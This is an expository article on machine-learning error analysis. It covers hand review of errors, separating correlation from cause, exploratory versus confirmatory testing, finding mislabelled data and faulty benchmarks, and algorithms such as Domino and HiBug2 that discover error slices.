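# From error analysis to actionable explanations of neural network failures

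## From a list of errors to an explanation someone can act on

Error analysis in machine learning is the examination of the cases a model got wrong to learn where and why it fails. These models are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. One common kind of network is the classifier, which assigns each input to a category, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers test a classifier on a held-out test set, a collection of inputs that were not used in training and whose correct answers (labels) are known. A case is misclassified if the network's category differs from the label, and accuracy is the share of cases where the two agree.

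Accuracy alone doesn't show where a model's errors are concentrated. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) imagine a medical system that is 95% accurate overall but highly unreliable for some patients, because most of its errors involve patients from an under-represented group.

Suppose a car maker tests a stop-sign detector on 10,000 images labelled as containing a stop sign, and the detector misses 1,000. Every error is a miss because the set has no images without a stop sign, so false alarms are impossible. An engineer looks through the 1,000 misses and notices a lot of snow. What has the engineer learned, and what should the company do about it?

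### Reading errors by hand

The traditional method is to sort errors by type in a spreadsheet and count them. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for developers, Ng (2022) recommends collecting about 100 misclassified examples from the development set, a held-out set that developers may look at while working on the model. Each example gets a row and each suspected type of error gets a column. For a cat detector, the columns might be "dog", "great cat" and "blurry". The developer ticks every column that applies, adds columns for new error types, and counts the ticks. If 5% of the errors are dogs mistaken for cats, even perfect handling of dogs would remove only 5% of the errors, raising a model's accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. If half the errors are dogs, the same work could raise it to 95%. Ng calls this share a "ceiling" on what a project can gain. Finding it takes under two hours and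 may save a team a month of wasted work.

Researchers still work this way. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines 100 outputs that an automatic judge had scored zero and sorts them into five categories. Errors in the reference labels or by the judge caused more than half of the zeros.

The method has well-known weaknesses. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (Gao, Singh and Mooney, 2022) calls it "onerous, time-consuming and hit-or-miss". It also tends to cover only a small share of the errors. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten published analyses, each of which examined 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total.

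*Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset* (Rondeau and Hazen, 2018) makes a more damaging complaint, that earlier work on the dataset "focused on errors, and ignored successes". In this reading test, a system gets a passage and a question and must pick out the words in the passage that answer the question. Rondeau and Hazen compared six systems on about 10,600 questions. All six gave an exactly right answer to 5,874 of them, and none gave even a partly right answer to 429. Someone who read only the 429 might well find convoluted passages and blame them for the failures. So Rondeau and Hazen checked how well measures of reading difficulty separate the easy questions from all the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Together the measures reached only 0.54, because hard passages were about as common where the systems succeeded. The number of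 question words near the answer did somewhat better, at 0.60, which is still modest and only just met their threshold for accepting a feature.

Nushi and colleagues at Microsoft Research built Pandora, a tool that includes successes as well as failures and covers more cases. It sorts all the test cases into clusters by content, then fits a decision tree to each cluster. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that predicts whether the system will fail. They tested Pandora on a system that writes captions for photographs, using 1,000 images and crowd workers who judged whether each caption was good enough for a visually impaired user. Overall, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory, but the rate was 100% for pictures of vegetables, 80% for baseball, and 45.5% for a cluster of men with phones, ties and hats. With 1,000 images split among 30 clusters, the average cluster has only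 33, so the rate for any single cluster is not very reliable. There is stronger evidence that performance varies between clusters. Trees fitted to each cluster separately predicted the workers' verdict correctly 75.6% of the time on images left out of the fitting, against 59.7% for one tree fitted to all the clusters together.

Pandora also separates *when* a system fails from *how* it fails, meaning which internal component goes wrong. The captioner's word detector, for instance, reported a cat in 20% of the images when only 3.8% contained one. Some of Pandora's findings needed human interpretation. In the kitchen cluster, captions tended to fail when the picture showed someone standing. Nushi and colleagues went back to the images and found that people preferred captions that mentioned cooking or preparing food. So although "standing" predicted failure well, a developer who tried to improve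 the recognition of standing people would have been working on the wrong problem.

### Four claims that sound like one

The engineer's remark that "the detector misses stop signs in snow" could mean any of the following:

1. These errors look alike. (Many of the missed signs are in snow.)
2. The model does worse on all cases of this kind. (It misses signs in snow more often than other signs.)
3. Factor C is the reason. (The snow itself makes it miss them.)
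4. Change A will help. (More snowy stop signs in the training data will reduce the misses.)

Leek and Peng (2015) write in *What is the question?* that the most common error in data analysis is mistaking the type of question being asked. Each of the four claims answers a different type of question and needs evidence that the claim before it does not supply.

For the first claim it is enough to look at the errors and agree on what they share. The second needs the successes as well. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, define the two quantities that people tend to confuse. A group's *error coverage* is the share of all errors that fall in the group. Its *error rate* is the share of the group's own cases that the model gets wrong. A line of algebra connects them:

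error rate of the group ÷ overall error rate = the group's share of all errors ÷ the group's share of all cases

Suppose snow appears in 30% of the missed images. If it also appears in 30% of the full 10,000, the right-hand side equals 1 and the detector handles snow exactly as well as everything else. The engineer noticed snow because the test set is full of it. (Ng's ceiling survives this, since it depends on coverage only: a cure for the snowy misses would still remove 30% of the errors. But the snow would no longer mark out a special weakness.)

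Barlow, a tool built by Singla and colleagues, found a real case where the ratio exceeds 1. It looks for visual features whose presence or absence is associated with failure. A standard image classifier misclassified 30.85% of purses. Among purses with little sign of a buckle, it misclassified 41.79%, and these accounted for 64% of all purse errors. By the formula, they make up about 47% of the purses. A group with an above-average error rate is an *error slice*, and a description of it in words ("purses without a visible buckle") is a *hypothesis* about where the model fails. The *performance gap* is the accuracy on all comparable cases minus the accuracy on the group, here about 11 percentage points.

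A gap still doesn't show why the model fails. Purses without buckles may also be softer or oddly shaped, and photographs with snow in them are taken in winter, when the light is poor. Singla and colleagues note that Barlow shows which features *correlate* with failure, and they leave it to human experts to work out what kind of failure it is and what to do. One possible cause is a *spurious correlation*, in which a feature appears with the right answer in the training data without determining it, as food does with plates.

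*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) shows how far the obvious explanation can mislead. Three systems that guess gender from a photograph had much lower accuracy on dark-skinned women than on other groups, so the second claim was well supported. Skin colour looked like the cause. The researchers then ran a *counterfactual test*, in which one suspected factor is changed and the rest are held constant to see whether the error appears or disappears. They altered the skin type in the pictures and kept all other features fixed, and the effect was minimal. They concluded that the gap probably arises from other features that go together with skin type. They turned next to hair, because most of the misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair. That observation was again a pattern in a set of errors, so they were back at the first claim, with hair length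 as the new candidate cause.

For someone who has to fix failures, a *root cause* is a feature of the input, the training data, the network or the surrounding system whose correction would have prevented them. Even a correct cause may not show which change to make. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives an example from language models. Causal tracing scrambles part of a model's input and then restores its internal states piece by piece, to find the layers that matter most when the model recalls a fact. The researchers tested whether those layers are also the best place to edit the fact, by making edits at different layers and measuring their success. Once they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing result explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success. This finding concerns one kind of cause, a location inside the network, and should not be extended to missing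 training data or bad labels. Still, it shows that the fourth claim needs its own experiment, which makes the change and then counts the errors again, both in the group and outside it.

The fourth claim can also be true when the third is false. A detector retrained on extra pictures of snowy stop signs may improve just because it has seen more stop signs. The company would be right to keep the new detector, but it would misunderstand why the detector improved, which will matter the next time it relies on the same reasoning.

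### Exploring and confirming

Even careful people can make the mistake of testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. Statisticians distinguish exploratory analysis, which searches data for hypotheses worth testing, from confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) says the confirmatory test should at the very least use different data from the exploratory analysis. *Preregistration of exploratory research*, an article about biomedicine, calls it a logical fallacy to discover an effect and confirm it in the same experiment.

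An engineer cannot confirm a pattern using only the errors in which they found it, because calculating an error rate also requires the successes. Adding the successes from the same test set only partly solves the problem. The engineer picked snow out of dozens of possible features because it stood out in those images, and some features stand out by chance.

*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) measures the effect of this luck in simulated data, using ordinary 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. When a regression tree (a relative of the trees in Pandora and Barlow) had chosen the group from the same data, and the data held no real pattern, the interval for the group's average contained the true value 36% of the time. For differences between clusters, the figure was 37%. With a strong real pattern, both figures returned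 to about 90%. So a huge performance gap will probably hold up when checked again, but engineers should worry about marginal ones.

Exploring the data is still worthwhile. Neufeld and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey on the folly of confirmation without exploration: "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" The simplest remedy they review is sample splitting, which means exploring one part of the data and testing on the rest. It allows any amount of informal exploration in the first part, but leaves less data for each step.

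In the practical version Ng recommends, a developer with a development set of 5,000 images and a 20% error rate moves a random 500 into an "Eyeball" set, which will contain about 100 errors to examine. The developer never looks at the other 4,500, the "Blackbox" set. If the model improves much faster on the Eyeball set than on the Blackbox set, the developer has been fitting the solution to the Eyeball images. In the stop sign example, the engineer would study about 100 misses in a random 1,000 images and keep the other 9,000 for checking the snow hypothesis. The engineer would also need a rule for deciding which of the 9,000 count as snowy, so the hypothesis has to be worded so that someone can apply it to an image without knowing whether the detector missed the sign.

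Results can shrink noticeably on the way from one set to another. Gao and colleagues had a program learn rules about where a system for answering questions about pictures goes wrong, and many of the rules pointed to questions that require reading text in the image. They discarded any rule that failed on a tenth of the development set kept aside for the purpose. Then they sent the questions matching the 40 best text rules to a second system that can read. On the development set, accuracy rose from 68.75% to 69.44%. On the official test set it rose from 69.64% to 69.82%, about a quarter of the gain. Choosing the rules on the development set is probably part of the reason, though the paper does not isolate it. (The gain was bound to be small anyway, as the rules flagged under 4% of the test questions.)

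Rondeau and Hazen were careful about successes, but they generated and tested their hypotheses on the same development set. Many other researchers do the same. *Position* (2024), which calls for rethinking empirical research in machine learning, describes most of that research as a mixture of exploration and "(supposedly) confirmatory research".

### What makes an explanation actionable

Even if the snow hypothesis holds up on the 9,000 images, the company still wants to know what to change. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the same demand of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They call a piece of interpretability work actionable if its insights guide people to take actions they would not have taken otherwise, toward a goal outside the field such as better performance or improved safety.

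They treat actionability as a matter of degree, along two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work states the action, from a vague "could inform safety research" to an exact specification. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action helps. An actionable explanation of a failure therefore names a specific change and comes with evidence that the change helps.

The engineer could send the company three reports that differ on these two dimensions. "The detector has trouble with winter conditions" is low on both because it proposes nothing to test. "Snow on the sign face hides the lettering, so add photographs of snow-covered signs to the training set and retrain" is fairly concrete but untested. The third report contains the same proposal along with a retrained detector, its miss rates on new snowy images and on all other images, and a comparison with a detector retrained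 on the same number of ordinary stop signs, so it is high on both. The comparison guards against being right for the wrong reason, since any extra stop signs might have improved the detector. Orgad and colleagues similarly want interpretability methods to be compared with plain alternatives such as prompting or further training.

They also complain more broadly that the field seldom asks for the third kind of report. A new method in mainstream machine learning has to improve results on an established benchmark, but an interpretability paper can succeed on novelty alone, and colleagues may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". As evidence they cite a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. This is weak evidence, because it depends on the reviewers' taste and nearly four in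 five papers were not flagged. They also cite the benchmark AxBench, which is stronger evidence because prompting and fine-tuning often steered a language model's behaviour better than the interpretability methods did.

Orgad and colleagues do not want every study to meet the standard at once. They write that exploratory work is "imperative to drive the field forward", and they agree with the researcher David Bau that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Their example is a 2021 paper that described certain layers of a language model as a kind of key-value memory. It recommended no particular action, and they place it low on both dimensions, but other researchers later used its description to develop methods for editing a model's facts.

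## Removing cases that are not the model's errors

A recorded error means the model's output and the label disagree, but the label may be wrong. So before looking for patterns in the 1,000 misses, the engineer should find out how many are the model's errors.

Some labels are wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a review of all 400,000 scanned pages in a standard test of document classification. About 3.8% of the pages had the wrong category although a correct one was available. Another 5.2% fitted none of the 16 categories, and 1.5% fitted at least two, although the format allows only one label per page. Questions can also be faulty. One arithmetic problem contradicts itself by changing the number of cattle stalls from ten to twenty halfway through. When a program marks answers, its tests may reject a correct one. A reviewer can correct a wrong label or add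 a missing acceptable answer, but usually has to drop a contradictory question.

Mislabelled cases are especially common among a model's errors, because a correct answer to a mislabelled case is scored as wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. According to the main relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those images were true hard cases, meaning correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything present.

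### Reviewing a sample by hand

The engineer can start with a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 misses. If people pick the pictures that look odd instead, the share of bad labels they find applies only to odd-looking pictures.

Reviewers should also judge each case without knowing which answer is the model's. If there are two candidate answers, reviewers can see both in random order. For the stop signs, they only need to answer "Is there a stop sign in this picture?" Some of the detector's successes should be mixed in so that reviewers can't assume it missed a sign in every picture.

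*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known review of ImageNet errors. It covers the 676 apparent mistakes that a large classifier made on a part of ImageNet for which earlier experts had already listed the acceptable labels. Five reviewers each examined the 221 answers that no earlier panel had judged, discussed every case on which they were not unanimous, and voted. They then went through the remaining mistakes again. They found that 298 of the 676 (44%) were not clear errors. The title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" and which the model classified as a bagel. The review was not blind, because the reviewers could see the model's answer and its confidence, and this may have made them more lenient. But their discussions turned up evidence that a lone reviewer would have missed, and they still judged about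 41% of the remaining 378 errors to be obvious mistakes.

For part of the work, Guo had one annotator label images without seeing any model's output. Some of the images were controls whose correct labels Guo already knew. The annotator was right on 86% of the controls and never called a good label bad, but missed 4 of the 14 bad labels. Correcting for those misses raised the estimated share of bad labels in one group of images from 41% to 57%. Because there were so few controls, the 95% interval for the corrected figure runs from 40% to 90%.

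With two or more reviewers, the engineer can measure how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two reviewers, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers agree on 90% of the pictures, and each finds no sign in 20% of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa is 0.22 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69. Larson and Leach report 0.74 on a related measure for several reviewers, a level conventionally called substantial. A low kappa often means that the instructions are vague, for example about whether to count a sign seen from behind or one on a billboard.

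In the invented stop-sign example, the reviewers find that 40 of the 200 sampled misses, or 20%, have no stop sign in the picture. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200), or 5.5 percentage points. Because the sample covers a fifth of all the misses, multiplying by a standard correction, √(800 ÷ 999), reduces the margin to about 5 points. So between 15% and 25% of the 1,000 misses are probably not the model's errors.

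The best estimate is 200 faulty cases. Removing them leaves 800 real misses among 9,800 pictures, which lowers the miss rate from the raw 10% to about 8.2%. Given the interval around the estimate of faulty cases, the miss rate is between 7.7% and 8.6%.

That interval accounts only for sampling error. Larson and Leach had estimated the share of bad labels from an earlier sample of their documents. The full review found a rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher, although sampling error should have been about 0.4 points. They suspect that people notice some mistakes only after seeing many examples of a category.

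The estimate also doesn't identify which of the other 800 recorded misses are faulty, though about 160 of them probably are. These may well be clustered. In the document test, 31% of the labels in the "letter" category were wrong, compared with 1.5% for résumés. Wrong labels can therefore produce a group of errors that looks like a weakness of the model, so someone should check the labels in any group the engineer plans to act on.

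### Letting a model flag the suspects

When a dataset is too large to review, a program can pick out the labels most worth checking. The best-known method is confident learning, which *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) built from earlier ideas. It needs only the labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities for each example. The classifier must not have trained on the example it is predicting, so the usual approach is to split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

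For every category *j*, the method sets a threshold:

t_j = the average probability of *j* over all examples labelled *j*

An example with a different label becomes a suspect if its probability for *j* reaches t_j. If several categories pass their thresholds, including the one on the label, the most probable one counts. Say that pictures labelled "jaguar" get an average jaguar probability of 0.7. A picture labelled "leopard" with a jaguar probability of 0.8 is then a suspect, provided that "leopard" doesn't also pass with a higher probability. Separate thresholds stop a category about which the model is overconfident from producing a flood of suspects. Counting the suspects for each pair of categories gives an estimate of how often people mistake one for the other. (The stop-sign set could not use this method as it stands. Every picture in it has the same label, so there are no "no sign"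 examples from which to calculate the other threshold.)

The method can flag correct labels because it judges them by a model's predictions, which may be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran confident learning on ten well-known test sets and showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. They confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 on ImageNet, but only 54 of 275 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The false alarms included correctly labelled images that were hard to classify, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine.

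This is the worst kind of false alarm for error analysis. If the company deleted every flagged picture, it might throw out the snow-covered signs that the detector can't recognise, and the detector would then appear to work well in snow. The theory behind the method doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. A human labeller is surely more likely to mislabel a snow-covered sign than a clean one.

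Confident learning also misses errors that people make consistently. Most of the "letters" that Larson and Leach relabelled were memos. A model trained on such labels learns to classify those memos as letters with high confidence, so its predictions match the wrong labels and the method does not flag them.

One way to tell hard cases from bad labels is to compare many models of different strength. Stronger models should choose the official answer more often than weaker ones if it is right, even if the question is hard, and less often if it is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) fitted both patterns to 114 models' answers to each question and ranked the questions by how much better the second pattern fitted. Of the top 200 questions, 95% had wrong official answers, but this was determined by an AI system that weighed up the judgements of strong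 models, so the result is somewhat circular.

Using AI models as reviewers saves labour, but their reliability varies with the images. Guo counted a label as wrong when both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol marked it wrong. On the ImageNet pictures chosen to test the models, 86% of the labels they both marked wrong were in fact wrong, and these made up 68% of all the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they found one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found.

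Disagreement between models and the official answer is also weaker evidence of a wrong answer key in some tests than in others. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a study of 12 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, in which nearly every disputed question had a wrong key. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, 65.4% of the checked flags were false alarms and 23.8% were confirmed mislabels.

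### How much of the error belongs to the test

The share of errors caused by faults in the test varies so much that a figure from one test is little use for another. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of fifteen older language-model tests. They gave every question to several models and inspected by hand any question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected mistakes in the answer key, removed badly written questions and counted the models' errors again. Faults in the test had caused 77% of the errors on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. The figure was 48% for the harder GSM8K, 5% for high-school mathematics and zero for two program-generated logic tests.

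Cleaning made the real failures easier to see. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models nearly always named the first. Vendrow and colleagues generated new questions of this form, and each of the three got more than 85% of them wrong. Later models still fail some easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a best score of 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time.

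Software tests raise the same problem. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a problem report from a real software project and must change the code to fix it. The benchmark then checks the fix with tests that the model can't see. Before the benchmark's release, three experts screened each candidate task, leaving 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

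They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test, for instance, called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem report, so a working fix with a differently named function would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem report didn't specify. These percentages describe tasks that a strong model tended to fail, so they shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

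OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Within five months it had audited that benchmark too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), an automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* also reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of that benchmark's expert-written mathematics problems.

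### Checking the successes

A wrong label can also hide a failure by matching the model's wrong prediction. If reviewers examine only the recorded errors, their corrections can only raise the model's measured accuracy.

Guo's work shows how large this bias can be. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of pictures that an earlier model could not classify, and about half of them come from ImageNet. When Guo kept the original labels for that half and also accepted any other categories the relabellers had found in each picture, the best model's accuracy rose eight points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only categories that were really present and left out pictures that contained none. This removed 26% of the model's errors but also 13% of its successes, and accuracy rose only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%.

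Coding benchmarks have false successes too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, and these rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests, nearly 20%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Stronger tests can also reject correct fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that *SWE-ABS* first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to one particular solution. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. Starting from failed tasks, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, is a poor way to find that fault, because lenient tests let wrong fixes pass.

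A model sometimes passes the tests for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter that the problem report did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

In the stop-sign set, a false success is a picture with no sign in which the detector reported one. The labels were supposed to rule out such false alarms, but they have turned out to be unreliable, so the reviewers also check a random 200 of the 9,000 successes. If they find a sign in every one, a common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on the share of false successes at 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%, which is 135 pictures. Removing that many would raise the miss rate only from 8.2% to 8.3%, so the engineer can keep the figure of 800 misses in 9,800.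 If 10 of the 200 had contained no sign, the detector would probably have raised around 450 false alarms, all of which the original test had counted as correct.

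## Grouping errors that belong together

Suppose reviewers have checked all 1,000 recorded misses and found that 200 are faulty, as predicted from the sample. That leaves 800 real misses among 9,800 pictures, too many to compare by eye. *Slice discovery* uses an algorithm to search for error slices that nobody has labelled in advance.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the problem formally. The algorithm receives a trained model and a labelled dataset. It returns one or more slicing functions, each of which takes an example and outputs 1 if the example belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. A group S counts as an error slice if

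accuracy on S < accuracy on everything outside S − ε

where ε is the smallest gap that matters to the user (10 percentage points in their experiments). The dataset should be separate from the training data. Networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, as Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, so few errors remain there to group.

A useful slice has a high error rate and members that share a characteristic a person can recognise, which researchers call coherence. Error rate alone is not enough, because a random handful of errors has an error rate of 100% but may have nothing in common. An algorithm can calculate error rate directly but has to approximate coherence, and the main methods do this using closeness in a feature space, shared tags or shared words.

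### Clustering first and describing afterwards

Photographs don't come with a list of their features, but a network can turn each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. With these numbers as coordinates, similar pictures lie close together, so an algorithm can look for clusters of errors. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, embeds everyday photographs with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

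The obvious approach is to add the model's loss (a number that is large when a prediction is bad) as one more coordinate and run a standard clustering program. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the hundreds of other coordinates drown out the loss. They fit a mixture model instead. It assumes that every example came from one of several clusters, and it adjusts the clusters to make the observed data as probable as possible. For examples *i* and clusters *j*, it maximises

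Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

- P(Sⱼ) is the share of all the data in cluster *j*.
- P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) measures how well the embedding zᵢ fits the cluster, which has the shape of a Gaussian cloud with its own centre and spread. This term favours clusters of similar pictures.
- P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of the cluster with the same correct label as example *i*.
- P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share for which the model made the same prediction. Together with the label term, it favours clusters with a single kind of outcome, such as all misses.

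The exponent γ sets how much weight similar outcomes get relative to similar pictures. In the stop-sign set every label is the same, so the label term always equals 1 and γ has an effect only through the prediction term. Suppose a missed sign could go into a cluster where the detector misses 90% of the signs or one where it misses 8%. With γ = 1, the prediction term is 0.9 ÷ 0.08, or about 11, times larger for the first cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which raises that ratio to about 32 billion. γ needs to be large because the embedding term combines up to 256 coordinates and can also differ enormously between clusters. They advise users to lower γ if the clusters look incoherent and to raise it if the model does well on them.

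Domino fits 25 clusters, starting each one from a single kind of outcome. It alternates between estimating which cluster each example belongs to and updating the clusters. It then keeps the clusters in which the predictions differ most from the labels, and finally looks for a phrase to describe each one.

Domino builds on an earlier method from d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*. Spotlight doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It searches the tested model's own final layer for one region with a high average loss, giving each example a weight of

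max(1 − τ · distance², 0)

where the distance is from the region's centre and τ controls the region's width. Without a lower limit on the total weight, the region could shrink onto the single worst example, so they require at least 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, the program reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

For a classifier that judges whether product reviews are positive, the first region Spotlight found contained reviews in Spanish. The classifier had been trained only on English and consistently called them negative. When d'Eon and colleagues instead sorted the reviews by loss, those with the highest loss were mostly mislabeled, such as a complaint that "One star is too high" labeled with four or five stars. Searching for regions helps to avoid such isolated label errors, although it can still find clusters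 of them.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, proposed a simpler variant, PlaneSpot. It compresses the embedding to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so a tiny cluster needs a very high error rate to come first.

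Yu and colleagues put coherence directly into the objective. Their method links each example to its nearest neighbours and chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ · lossᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* is among *i*'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards choosing examples that the model handles badly, and the second rewards choosing examples that are neighbours of each other. A cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice. Since the method needs only losses, it also works for detectors. On a set of driving scenes it found a group of pedestrians photographed at night, for whom a standard detection score fell from 71.4% to 53.8%.

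Researchers compare such methods by planting weaknesses in a model and checking whether an algorithm finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases by making one kind of example rare in the training data, tying the label to an irrelevant feature, or mislabelling one kind of example. Domino found 36% of the planted weaknesses, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers on drawings of simple shapes and on photographs, after mislabelling every training example in the planted groups. Yu and colleagues used a public version of the Domino test.

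| Method | Planted weaknesses found, drawings (Plumb and colleagues) | Planted weaknesses found, photographs (Plumb and colleagues) | Top ten members that belong to a planted rare slice (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 18% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 29% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 53% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% | not tested |
| Yu and colleagues' method | not tested | not tested | 61% |

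PlaneSpot came first in its developers' tests but last in Yu and colleagues' test, where their own method came first. The rankings are therefore a poor guide to which method will work best on new data. The drop in performance from drawings to photographs is more informative, especially because Plumb and colleagues used a more lenient standard for the photographs. Real models probably have several weaknesses, and Plumb and colleagues also found that every method did worse in that case, often because it merged the weaknesses into one group.

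An engineer may not need these grouping methods to find a weakness caused by a spurious correlation. When a planted slice came from such a correlation, a plain confusion matrix (a table that counts each combination of label and prediction) did better than Domino's mixture model on everyday photographs. The matrix takes seconds to make, so it is worth checking first. The stop-sign set is an exception because its table has only the entries "found" and "missed".

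The grouping also depends on the choice of embedding. On everyday photographs, embeddings from outside networks beat the tested classifier's own by nearly 15 points, though by much less when the cause was a spurious correlation. A classifier that relies on an irrelevant feature has to represent it, so its own embedding is more useful in that case. For a detector, an embedding of the whole picture may mostly describe the landscape. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that Domino and several similar methods were designed for whole images and do not explicitly support the analysis of individual objects. The engineer would probably do better to embed a crop around each sign.

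Other methods use different measures of similarity. Some cluster errors by the training examples that influenced them, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses concepts that people can name.

### Describing first and grouping afterwards

Data in a table already have named features. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduces Slice Finder, which combines column values into slices such as "country = Germany and gender = male". It starts with single conditions and adds more, favoring slices with few conditions and many cases. A slice must pass a significance test and have a large enough effect, measured as the difference in average loss divided by the typical spread of the losses. For a model that predicts income from census data, the average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women. It was highest, at 0.56, for the about 400 people with doctorates.

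In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) create such columns for images. They ask a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by showing it pairs of images and asking how they differ. Each attribute has a list of possible tags; for the stop signs, "weather" might have "clear", "rain", "snow" and "fog". The model then gives every image one tag for each attribute, and a slice is any combination of tags.

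The number of combinations grows very quickly. With 72 attributes, the most that Chen and colleagues tested, and four tags for each, there would be about 3.8 million slices with three tags. HiBug2 avoids checking most of them because adding a tag can never add pictures to a slice. It ignores slices with fewer than ten pictures, so if only eight pictures show snow at night, it can skip "snow, night, tilted sign" and every other combination that contains "snow, night". A combination of three tags is therefore worth counting only if each of its three pairs has at least ten pictures, and HiBug2 builds the candidates by joining pairs that meet this threshold and share a tag.

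The same argument doesn't work for accuracy, because a detector may do well in snow and well at night but badly in snow at night. The search therefore can't drop a slice just because the model does well on it. After the enumeration, HiBug2 removes any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice that contains it, since the extra tag doesn't help explain the errors.

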